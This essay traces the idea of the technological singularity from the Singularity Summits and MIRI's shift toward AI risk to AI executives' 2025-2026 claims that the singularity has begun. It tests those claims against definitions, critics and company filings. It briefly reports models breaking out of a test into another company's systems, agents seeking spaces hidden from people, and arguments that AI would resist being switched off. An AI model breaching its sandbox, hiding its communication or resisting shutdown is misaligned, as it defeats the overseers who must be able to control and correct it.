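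The links to other companies are weaker. Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke in 2012 as one of a group of young people Thiel was paying to skip university. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took part in a 2011 phone call in which Tallinn and the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky discussed the Institute's work. These contacts show that a few future leaders of the industry knew the Institute's ideas early, but not that the ideas led them to found companies. Hassabis, at least, still uses the vocabulary. He told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people would one day see they had been standing in the "foothills of the singularity".

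### The split and the sale of the Summit

Yudkowsky had wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Within months of founding the Institute he began to doubt that a very intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent, and over the next few years he concluded that it would not. The Institute's official purpose slowly shifted in the same direction. In 2007 the aim was to develop "safe, stable" self-modifying AI. By 2010 it included improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. In the 2013 version, research and raising awareness came first, and the Institute would build a superhuman intelligence itself only "as necessary".

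Other people at the Summits stayed hopeful. Voss asked his audience to imagine the equivalent of 100,000 PhD scientists working on ageing day and night. Both camps believed superintelligence was possible and would be enormously powerful, but they disagreed about what would happen if nobody took special precautions. Thiel's fear of a late singularity makes sense if the default outcome is good, because each year of delay would mean deaths that superintelligence could have prevented. If the default outcome is bad, delay gives researchers time to avoid it.

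The hopeful side had its own organisation, Singularity University, which Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis had founded. It opened in 2009 at a NASA research park in Silicon Valley and taught business leaders and entrepreneurs about fast-improving technologies. Its corporate partners included Google, Nokia and Cisco. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, the Singularity Institute's name and the web address singularity.org. It planned a bigger event that would also cover energy, medicine and entrepreneurship.

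The Singularity Institute explained the sale in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that twelve years of building a movement had attracted enough supporters and potential researchers, and that the money should now go to research. Most of the proceeds went into a fund for a "Friendly AI team". The same newsletter describes advanced AI as a threat to human survival because a machine might use up the resources people need without meaning them any harm. This is close to Omohundro's point about resource acquisition. In January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) wrote that it wanted to avoid confusion with Singularity University, and that researchers felt awkward about working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name.

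The word "singularity" thus became associated with the optimists, and the people most worried about an intelligence explosion largely stopped using it for their own work. Muehlhauser said at the time of the sale that the word's meaning had broadened since 2000.

MIRI was supposed to help produce some later Summits, but its list of programmes ends in 2012. Singularity University later held its own summits, aimed more at business. It also began converting to a private company around the time of the purchase, and Google ended a grant of $1.5 million a year, according to Wikipedia's *Singularity University*. The chronology of MIRI lists EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference, as the event that eventually took up the Summit's interest in long-term risks. By 2024, MIRI had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development. Yudkowsky, who once hoped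 to build a self-improving AI by 2010, now campaigns to stop anyone from building one.

### The comparison with religion

Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He repeated the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke that it was the rapture for nerds. The rapture is the belief of some Christians that Jesus will lift the faithful to heaven before the world's final troubles. The Daily Grail makes the comparison at greater length, describing a materialist religion with charismatic leaders, in which the singularity saves people who fear death and do not believe in an afterlife.

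Some of what happened at the Summits supports the comparison with religion. In 2009 the master of ceremonies introduced Kurzweil as the reason everyone was there, and a few people tried to start a standing ovation, but The New Atlantis (2009) reported that it didn't catch on. Miller predicted that as belief in the singularity spread, people would take more care to stay alive until it came, and more of them would pay to have their bodies frozen in case they died first. A movement with written principles, an expected date and a promise of escape from death does look something like a church. But Chalmers's talk, a careful step-by-step argument about whether the singularity would happen at all, was not much like a sermon, and the same critical magazine called it "far and away the best talk of the day".

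Even a close resemblance to religion would not make the forecast false. A physicist who warned in 1955 that a single war could destroy most of the world's cities was also predicting something like the end of the world, and the bombs were real. Parallels with religion are also easy to find. By 2010 Vinge thought one credible route to the singularity was a "Digital Gaia", in which many small processors embedded in everyday objects would together become intelligent. He pointed out that its nearest religious parallel was animism, the belief that spirits live in natural things, which has nothing to do with an apocalypse. If almost any forecast about new kinds of mind resembles some religion, we learn very little from the resemblance.

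The criticism is a good reason not to take believers' word for it. People who badly want to live forever may be too easily persuaded that this will become possible in time. If so, their confidence is weak evidence, and so is the number of people who share it. Kurzweil answers that his forecasts rest on data about computing. This is the right kind of answer because anyone can check the data without sharing his hopes, but the data support his forecasts about chips better than those about immortality.

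The suspicion of wishful thinking can also be tested. If it is correct, people should tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, a pattern known as the Maes–Garreau law. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions and did not find it. However, the Singularity Institute added a note to its newsletter warning that the findings rest on an error in the dataset. That undermines both this result and the paper's support for the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away.

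Yudkowsky's career partly supports and partly undercuts the comparison between belief in the singularity and religion. In 1996 he predicted that the singularity would come in 2021, and he soon changed the date to 2025, which looks like a preacher revising a prophecy. But he also gave up the comforting half of the belief and kept the frightening half, which a wish for salvation does not explain. A critic can answer that fear has always been part of religion too.

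## What industry leaders have said since 2025

Since 2025, several heads of AI companies have described the singularity as happening now. Speakers at the Singularity Summits had expected it in the future, as far as the programmes and reports show. Within eighteen months, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described humanity first as past the event horizon, then as in the singularity, and later as on the eve of it. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, thinks the singularity has started. Demis Hassabis, who went to the 2010 Summit to find money for DeepMind, describes the present as only the foothills of the singularity.

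The last column of the table gives the sense that best fits each speaker's surrounding remarks, though some remarks fit more than one.

| Date | Speaker | Words | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are past the event horizon" | Accelerating change, with early self-improvement |
| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" | Intelligence explosion, at its very start |
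| January 2026 | Elon Musk, xAI | "we have entered the technological singularity" | Accelerating change, past a point of no return |
| 31 January 2026 | Musk | "Just the very early stages of the singularity" | Unclear |
| 29 April 2026 | Altman | "somehow in the takeoff" | Accelerating change |
| 19 May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "foothills of the singularity" | A new era around the arrival of AGI |
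| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | AI that surpasses people |
| By August 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "the AI exponential" | Accelerating change |
| October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "early stages of the singularity" | Accelerating change, led by AI in science |
| 6 December 2026 | Altman | "on the eve of the singularity" | Prediction horizon |

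### The gentle singularity

Altman began his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* by announcing that "the takeoff has started". Writers on AI usually use "takeoff" to mean the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Fortune (2025) took the essay's title as a sign that Altman was among those who expect a slow takeoff.

His case for a takeoff depends on feedback loops. He wrote that scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times as productive, and that the same tools would help researchers build better AI. He admitted that this was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code autonomously, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The value AI creates also attracts money for more data centres, which run more capable AI. Later, once people had built the first million robots by conventional means, those robots might mine minerals, drive trucks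 and run factories to make more robots.

If people keep choosing the direction of research and checking the results, AI could speed up that research for many years without ever improving itself autonomously.

Altman writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and will probably feel "impressive but manageable" to people living through it. He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He also thinks people soon treat each advance as routine, so those who were amazed that AI could write a good paragraph start asking when it will write a novel.

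In one passage, Altman wrote that if AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress will obviously be quite different. These would be 10-fold and 120-fold speed-ups, and either would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. Altman does not explain how progress could jump that much and still follow the "one smooth curve" he also expects.

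Altman also predicted in the essay that 2026 would probably bring systems that could find novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that do useful tasks in the real world. He was right about the novel insights. By August, OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the company told Axios (*AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*).

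Vinge's followers used "event horizon" to mean a limit on what people can foresee, which can't be what anyone making such forecasts means. The metaphor is now mostly about irreversibility, since nothing can get back out of a black hole's horizon. Altman seems to have had this property in mind, and Musk has referred to it explicitly.

### Whether Altman's statements are consistent

At the start of 2025, Altman posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side". He gave two explanations of it, one of which was that nobody can know when the critical moment of a takeoff happens.

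At a conference on 29 April 2026, Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, told Altman that Stripe had more or less arbitrarily decided that the singularity began on 1 January, which made the day of the conference day 119. Altman replied that it did feel as if "we are somehow in the takeoff" and accepted the date as a reasonable guess, according to the transcript of *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026). He said that models had become very good around the turn of the year, especially at coding, and that each week now felt a little different from the last. That date is at least six months later than the one in Altman's essay, but the exchange was half a joke and deserves little weight.

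On the Relentless podcast, released on 25 July, Sam Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". He and his colleagues used to discuss that moment over lunch about a decade earlier, without much seriousness. A few days before the remark, OpenAI had disclosed a security incident in which its models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interpreted him as claiming that AI could now improve itself, but he doesn't say that in any of the podcast remarks it quotes. Altman said that the singularity would be "hugely positive", but he did not explain how he knew it had come.

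In an episode of the a16z podcast released on 6 December, Sam Altman said that people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*).

Taken literally, the July and December statements contradict each other, because the singularity cannot have begun by July and still be about to begin in December. The June 2025 statement fits with the December one, because someone falling into a very large black hole crosses the event horizon without feeling anything unusual and reaches the singularity later. But nobody past a real event horizon can stop, and by December Altman wanted AI companies to agree on limits.

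More charitably, he may have used the word for two different things. In July it could have meant a period of rapid discovery that was already under way. In December he was talking about the next generation of models. He said that current models could obviously make new discoveries, but that upcoming ones, given a lot of computing power and some kind of data loop, would invent things that had been impossible before, from new chips to nanobots and space elevators. If the singularity starts with those inventions, it is fair to call December 2026 its eve, and the July claim holds only in the weaker sense that rapid discovery had begun.

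Altman's view of what to do has changed more than his timeline. In the 2025 essay he wanted the industry to solve the alignment problem, by making AI reliably pursue what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He wrote that most of the path ahead was "now lit". On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their plan would require safeguards before each increase in capability.

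A week later, on the podcast, Altman said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if "we push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, thought he wanted governments to impose the limits, while Stanciuc thought he wanted the labs to agree on them. Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said he had found this conclusion hard to accept.

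These remarks are the best evidence of what he thinks has happened so far. He worries about starting full recursive self-improvement, so he does not believe that anyone has started it yet. In July, then, he was probably not claiming that AI had begun to improve itself without people.

Altman wants the limits so that people can "understand and make good predictions about the future", and he fears that they may find it harder to control what they can't understand. The cap would keep humanity from reaching a point beyond which it can't predict what comes next. Altman told his hosts that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029, only three years away. In 2025 he had found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, ten years away. These remarks are only weak evidence that he can now predict less far ahead, because he had also told the podcaster Theo Von in July 2025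 that "no one knows what happens next" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*).

He does not think the limit has to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter. If the limit is relative to people, it would rise with them. Vinge had made a similar concession to Moravec.

### Musk's changing evidence

Musk has been more consistent than Altman about the date. In an interview with Peter Diamandis published in early January 2026, as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, he said that "we have entered the technological singularity". According to LaPresse, he compared it to an event horizon, a point of no return, and said AI was growing exponentially because of better algorithms, chips and data.

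All of that could be true without an intelligence explosion. Companies can buy more chips and people can write better algorithms, as they did for years before 2026. Exponential growth does not imply a point of no return either, because a quantity with a constant doubling time grows by the same factor every decade.

Later that month, people cited Moltbook, a social network where AI agents posted messages to one another, as evidence that the singularity had begun. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that can manage a calendar, browse the web and send messages for its owner. Some agents exchanged technical advice, one complained about its owner, and one called for private spaces where people could not read agents' messages. On 30 January an investor posted that "we're in the singularity", and Musk replied "Yeah". The next day he called it "just the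 very early stages", according to *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026).

Moltbook is closest to Vinge's second route, in which a large computer network and its users become superhumanly intelligent together. But agents do not become more intelligent just by talking to one another, and some of the most sensational posts may have come from people, or from bots following people's instructions. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who once worked for Musk, was more careful. He thought the network resembled a "toddler version" of the early stages of many science-fiction stories about AI takeover, but he was sure that it was a computer security nightmare. He also pointed out that nobody had connected so many capable agents before and the indirect effects were hard to anticipate.

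Musk added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. This is correct, since the Sun puts out roughly 20 trillion times as much power as people use. Human energy use would have to double about 44 times to match it, which would take around 1,500 years at 2 percent growth a year. By this measure, humanity will be in an early stage for a very long time, whether or not AI improves itself.

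*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in late July Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about recent advances in AI. Axios quotes a fuller version, in which his reason was that AI was "already superhuman at many things". That is correct, but machines have been superhuman at arithmetic since the 1940s and at chess since the 1990s. To support his claim, Musk would have to say which abilities matter, and the obvious candidate is the ability to do AI research.

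His three statements could describe one process that began around the start of 2026. But he supported them with different kinds of evidence, first growth in computing, then chatty agents and then superhuman performance, and none of it shows AI designing better AI.

### Foothills, glimpses and exponentials

Hassabis closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". He and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand. A few hours later he told Semafor that he interprets the word "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in".

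That would put the singularity in the present, which is hard to reconcile with being only in its foothills. He was clearer at Stanford the same week. According to the transcript by McDowell (2026), he described the singularity as a new human era around the arrival of AGI, which he expects in 2030, give or take a year. He said people looking back in ten years will realise they were in its foothills in 2026. On this account, the approach to the singularity has begun, but the main change is still to come.

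He estimates that AGI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times as fast, over a decade instead of a century. This claim is about human history as a whole, so it belongs with accelerating change. In May he based his view on a combination of developments rather than a single breakthrough: agents had become useful, coding was starting to work properly, and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics.

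Hassabis told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*) that the industry was seeing "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive, but that systems were not yet improving by themselves. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, went further in November and called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google's recent gains. Hassabis also admitted that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms, and at Stanford he criticised some of his peers for being far too certain.

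A year earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had made a direct claim about self-improvement without using the word "singularity". In an open letter of 30 July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that in the previous few months Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and he called the improvement slow but undeniable. The letter included no measurements, so readers could not tell whether he meant models that write their own training exercises, agents that tune other programs, or something more.

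Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios. Mathematically, this is more modest than "singularity", because an exponential curve has no special date. But once AI does all the research, progress stays exponential only if the returns to research are exactly 1. Anthropic says that its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. If that happens, progress may be slower or faster than exponential.

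Jack Clark, a co-founder of the same company, has no such reservations about the word "singularity". On 17 October 2026 he gave a lecture titled "Inside the Event Horizon" at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In the published text, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), he wrote that it was evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". He was convinced by a year in which AI began to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. He and Amodei see the same models and internal results, so their different vocabulary probably reflects taste more than evidence.

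### The boldest words go with the loosest sense

The statements that the singularity has begun are mostly about accelerating change. Altman's essay, his exchange with Collison, Musk's January interview and Clark's lecture all describe progress that is very fast and getting faster. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, summarises the mood among Silicon Valley's leaders in November as a belief that AI now drives change faster than people can keep up with. This belief also draws slightly on the idea of a prediction horizon, since people who can't keep up with events will also struggle to foresee them.

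The same leaders are more cautious when they talk specifically about AI improving AI. Altman called it "larval", Zuckerberg saw glimpses of slow improvement, and Hassabis called it "soft". In December 2026 Altman still described full self-improvement as a button that someone might push. In these statements, none of them claims that an intelligence explosion is under way in the strict sense, where the speed-up keeps growing without more people or chips.

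In August, Axios defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution and used that definition to frame the executives' remarks, but noted that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's complaint that none of the chief executives has defined the term. This is a little unfair to Hassabis, who did try.

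### A singularity without a break

Earlier accounts of the singularity, from the conversation Ulam recalled to Vinge's image of an opaque wall across the future, described it as a break in history. Altman still uses the word, but for a continuous process. He writes in his essay that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is a single smooth curve.

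Altman is right about exponential curves. As Philip Winston's graph demonstrated, the steep part moves with the observer. But if the curve looks the same from every point, it cannot be evidence that the takeoff has started. Someone looking ahead from 1800 could also have seen a vertical curve. Altman needs some further fact to distinguish 2025 from other years, and the only one he offers is the feedback loop, which he describes as larval.

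Altman's and Kurzweil's predictions differ less than Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests in contrasting Altman's gradual transformation with an unmistakable break in Kurzweil's. Kurzweil also expects a smooth curve and has rejected the idea of a sudden explosion. Unlike Altman, he gives a clear test of his prediction, because anyone alive in 2045 will be able to see whether people have merged with machines. In Altman's essay, some people will "probably decide to 'plug in'" while many others live much as before.

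Gradual change can still produce a fundamentally different way of life. Altman imagines that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would call modern jobs fake and think that people with so much food and luxury were playing games to entertain themselves. No single year marks the change from the farmer's world to ours. But this example describes the last thousand years, which nobody calls a singularity. To count as one, the coming change has to be much faster as well as large, which Hassabis tries to express by comparing it with the Industrial Revolution.

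Dropping the break from the claim also makes it harder to test. If wonders quickly become routine, ordinary daily life is no evidence against a singularity, even though each new model ability looks like evidence for one. In December Altman said that AI would make things so cheap that GDP might fall even as lives improved greatly, which makes testing the claim harder still. However, his essay does contain one usable test, which is whether a field of research completes what used to be a decade's work in a year, as judged by independent researchers. A smooth continuation of the old trend would not have produced that result.

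### Fixed weights and successive models

In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue that Altman was wrong to say this in July. They attribute to Vinge a definition in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself, and they argue that today's systems meet neither condition. This definition is narrower than Vinge's own account, since only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence was AI in the usual sense, but it reasonably describes an intelligence explosion.

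Their argument about self-improvement starts from how language models work. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. After that, the weights stay fixed, so the model learns nothing from the work it does. To make it smarter, a company has to train it again, which takes new data that people have selected, tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of energy.

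This describes a single model well, but an intelligence explosion does not require a model that changes itself. I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines. One model can write code, produce training data and test ideas for its successor. Engineers then train the successor. Its weights are also fixed, but it is better and helps develop the next model.

Riemer and Peter anticipate part of this reply. They accept that models generate training data, adjust prompts and write the software around themselves, but object that each improvement is part of a loop that people start. That was accurate in 2026, when the loop still depended on people to choose the research goals, validate the results and run the computing infrastructure.

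A better test than who starts the loop is how much of the work between one model and the next people still have to do, and whether that share is falling. If an engineer gave one instruction and AI then designed, trained and checked ten generations of models over the following year, a person would have started the process, but it could still be an intelligence explosion. Altman assumes this kind of process in his image of a button.

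Fixed weights do affect the speed of self-improvement. A human researcher can learn from a failed experiment and work differently the next day. A model can keep notes in a file and read them back, but its abilities don't change lastingly without more training. If that takes months, each cycle of self-improvement takes longer, which by Ord's argument about generation times limits how fast the process can grow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they can't learn. The objection is therefore a reason to expect slower self-improvement, and it would no longer apply if developers found a way for models to learn as they work.

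### Whether there is a scale to climb

Riemer and Peter's other main objection is to the idea that AI could "surpass" human intelligence. Human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs, acts in the world and learns through its senses. A model is trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes and drafts contracts better than nearly everyone, but it fails at some tasks that any child can do. They argue that it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent, because people and machines cannot be measured on the same scale.

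The critics are probably right that no single number captures intelligence. Ord's point about chess ratings raises a similar difficulty, because the same progress looks linear on one scale and exponential on another. The objection weakens Musk's version of the claim most, because "superhuman at many things" leaves open how many things and which ones count.

The unevenness of AI's abilities, which Riemer and Peter emphasise, is a much weaker objection to the argument for an intelligence explosion than to the broader transformation that Altman and Hassabis describe. An intelligence explosion needs only the ability to find improvements to AI, and an AI that could not tie a shoelace might still be better at that than any person. Researchers can measure this ability without a general scale, for instance by comparing how long people and AI systems take to reach the same reduction in training cost.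 The broader transformation would require many more abilities, so unevenness could slow it down a lot.

Their objection also creates a problem for people who agree with them that AI needs guardrails. OpenAI's November proposal would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but without a common scale, nobody can tell when a system has reached that limit. Regulators would need to set separate thresholds for particular abilities, such as breaking into computers or conducting AI research, and decide which people to compare the system with.

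### Goals of their own

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, made a different objection in July. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of an AI would be only one part of the singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, and neither had happened. The models in OpenAI's security incident were trying to complete a task people had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

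Riemer and Peter make the same point by describing how agents work. An agent runs a language model in a loop, and the software around the model stores the goal and feeds it back in at every step. Without the loop and the prompt, nothing happens inside the model. They warn that people infer a mind from fluent text and so mistake a security failure for a sign that the AI has awakened.

Jackson's facts are correct, but his requirement is not part of any of the three senses. Even if every system pursued goals that people had given it, technology could accelerate, the future could become unforeseeable and AI could design better AI. An instruction to build a more capable successor would be enough. It also does not matter where the software stores the goal, as long as the system keeps acting on it.

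People can set an AI system's goals and still not control it. Omohundro's argument about drives implies that even a program built only to prove theorems would have a reason to acquire more computers and avoid being switched off. A system can do unintended harm through the methods it chooses, even if people chose its purpose. Jackson puts more weight on whether AI stays aligned with human intentions than on whether the singularity has arrived.

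His objection is strongest against Vinge's description of a runaway "beyond any hope of control". By that standard, the singularity had not begun in July, because people could still stop the machines. Altman's December call for limits implies that he agrees, since limits are useful only while someone can enforce them.

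## How much the leaders' statements prove

Most of the executives who announced the singularity offered little data, so listeners have to decide how far to trust them. A reasonable argument for trusting them is that they see models and internal results that outsiders cannot, report what they believe, and use the word "singularity" in a fixed sense. If all of that is true, their agreement is good evidence, just as three doctors agreeing on a diagnosis is good evidence to a patient who can't read the scans.

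The premise that "singularity" is used in one fixed sense is the easiest to reject, since Altman alone has said both that humanity is in the singularity and that it is about to enter it. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus argues that none of several common definitions has been met. He says that technology has not escaped people's control, because they can still switch AI off, and that they have not merged with machines. He also doesn't think the future has become impossible to foresee. Finally, he lists ten things that a machine better than everyone at everything should be able to do, and counts at most two that current AI can do.

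Marcus is right to choose a definition and then check whether it is met. But most of the executives seem to have meant only that progress is very fast and getting faster. He barely tests that claim, and instead refutes stronger ones that most of them didn't make.

Even if the leaders shared a definition, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. They watch the same trends and listen to one another, so their judgments are not independent. Marcus thinks Altman is simply copying Musk.

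### What insiders can see

Executives do have better access to AI systems than anyone else, and the gap may grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The usual reason was that selling such a system would help competitors.

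Even people with access to the models may not notice an acceleration. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). If a company with all its own records can miss a change of pace, a chief executive's impression of the past few weeks is a poor way to detect one.

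Insiders have still forecast AI better than many of their critics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts expected somewhat slower progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who took a leader's "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have had a fairly accurate forecast.

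The largest forecasting miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he also marks down his own forecasts. His results are a good reason to take executives seriously when they make predictions that can be scored, but "We are in the singularity" can't be scored until somebody defines the term.

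### Commercial interest

Marcus writes that for a modern chief executive, making outlandish claims is "practically in the job description". The money at stake makes this easy to believe, since investors who expect AI to improve itself will pay more for a share of the company that owns it. Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said it could be one of three American companies to go public that year at more than $1 trillion each.

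Musk made his January announcement as xAI closed its $20 billion funding round. The timing is only weak evidence that he was trying to attract investors, because investors have mostly made up their minds by the time a round closes, and Musk's companies raise money so often that almost any remark of his will fall near a deal.

Musk's record of predictions is a better reason for doubt. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will 'make AGI' after years of wrong AI predictions* reports that in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. Every year from 2019 to 2025, he said Tesla would deliver full self-driving by the end of the year. Electrek also argues that Tesla's market value of roughly $1.5 trillion depends on investors seeing it as an AI and robotics company, since its car deliveries fell by 9 percent in 2025. Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any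 human by the end of the year and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here*.

A statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10 percent chance of being true, then hears it from an executive who would make it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. The listener should raise the estimate only to about 14 percent. If the claim came instead from someone with nothing to sell, who would make it 90 percent of the time if it were true but only 10 percent of the time if it were false, the listener should raise the estimate to 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but Musk is clearly closer to the first case.

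Critics also have track records. Todd notes that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a forecast about AI and mathematics in July 2025, Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt among the few people who foresaw the progress.

### Statements that cost something

A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Altman and Brockman's call for a cap on superintelligence may not meet that test, even though a cap would restrict what OpenAI could sell. Calling for a cap doesn't restrict the company until the cap exists, and a leading company might even gain from one that stopped others catching up. Anthropic takes a similar position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

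Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is "not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives soften their language for the press. His testimony is fairly good evidence that the leaders are sincere about the danger, but not that an intelligence explosion has begun, which he did not claim in that post.

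Coxon's account also complicates the charge of hype. A company that wants investors has a motive to exaggerate how powerful its AI will be and to understate how dangerous it might be. Mowshowitz sees such understatement in Anthropic's prospectus, which mentions human extinction only briefly.

Companies have also committed a great deal of money. Chan and colleagues write that AI companies are deploying more capital, relative to the size of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $895.4 billion in computing commitments. That is about 13 years of revenue at the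 third-quarter rate of $17 billion.

Few people would commit that much to something they privately thought was nonsense. But the same chips also serve paying customers, so the total doesn't show how much Anthropic is betting on self-improvement. Anthropic is also betting on something it still hopes to achieve.

### A podcast and a securities filing

Under US securities law, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement misstated an important fact, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. A podcast remark carries much less legal risk, partly because courts tend to treat vague enthusiasm as something no sensible investor would rely on. Executives therefore probably speak more loosely on podcasts than their lawyers let them write in filings.

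Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November 2026 is the most careful company statement on the subject. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which Zinner explains in detail. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace. AI, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

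In the filing, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

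Doubling the pace of progress is much less than making years of progress in months. But the condition about further acceleration comes close to describing the growing speed-up that distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a useful tool. Anthropic has therefore come close to formally stating that an explosion is coming, but it placed the decisive part in the future.

The legal setting adds only limited weight to this statement. The law does not usually punish an honest opinion that turns out to be wrong, and shareholders are more likely to sue over a risk the company left out than over one it exaggerated. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It also redacted some of its forecasts from METR's public assessment, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

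Still, the filing doesn't look like publicity. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. Meeting the threshold also creates extra work under the company's policy, including plans to record critical AI development and watch staff and AI systems for worrying behaviour.

Jack Clark's statements differ in a similar way. In September he co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which concludes that productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching that level. In an October lecture, he told the IMF that the early stages of the singularity had arrived. He can hold both views because the lecture was about AI's effect on science, but someone who heard only the lecture could easily have missed the difference.

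### People with less at stake

Field and colleagues found that, among the 25 researchers in their study, those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth.

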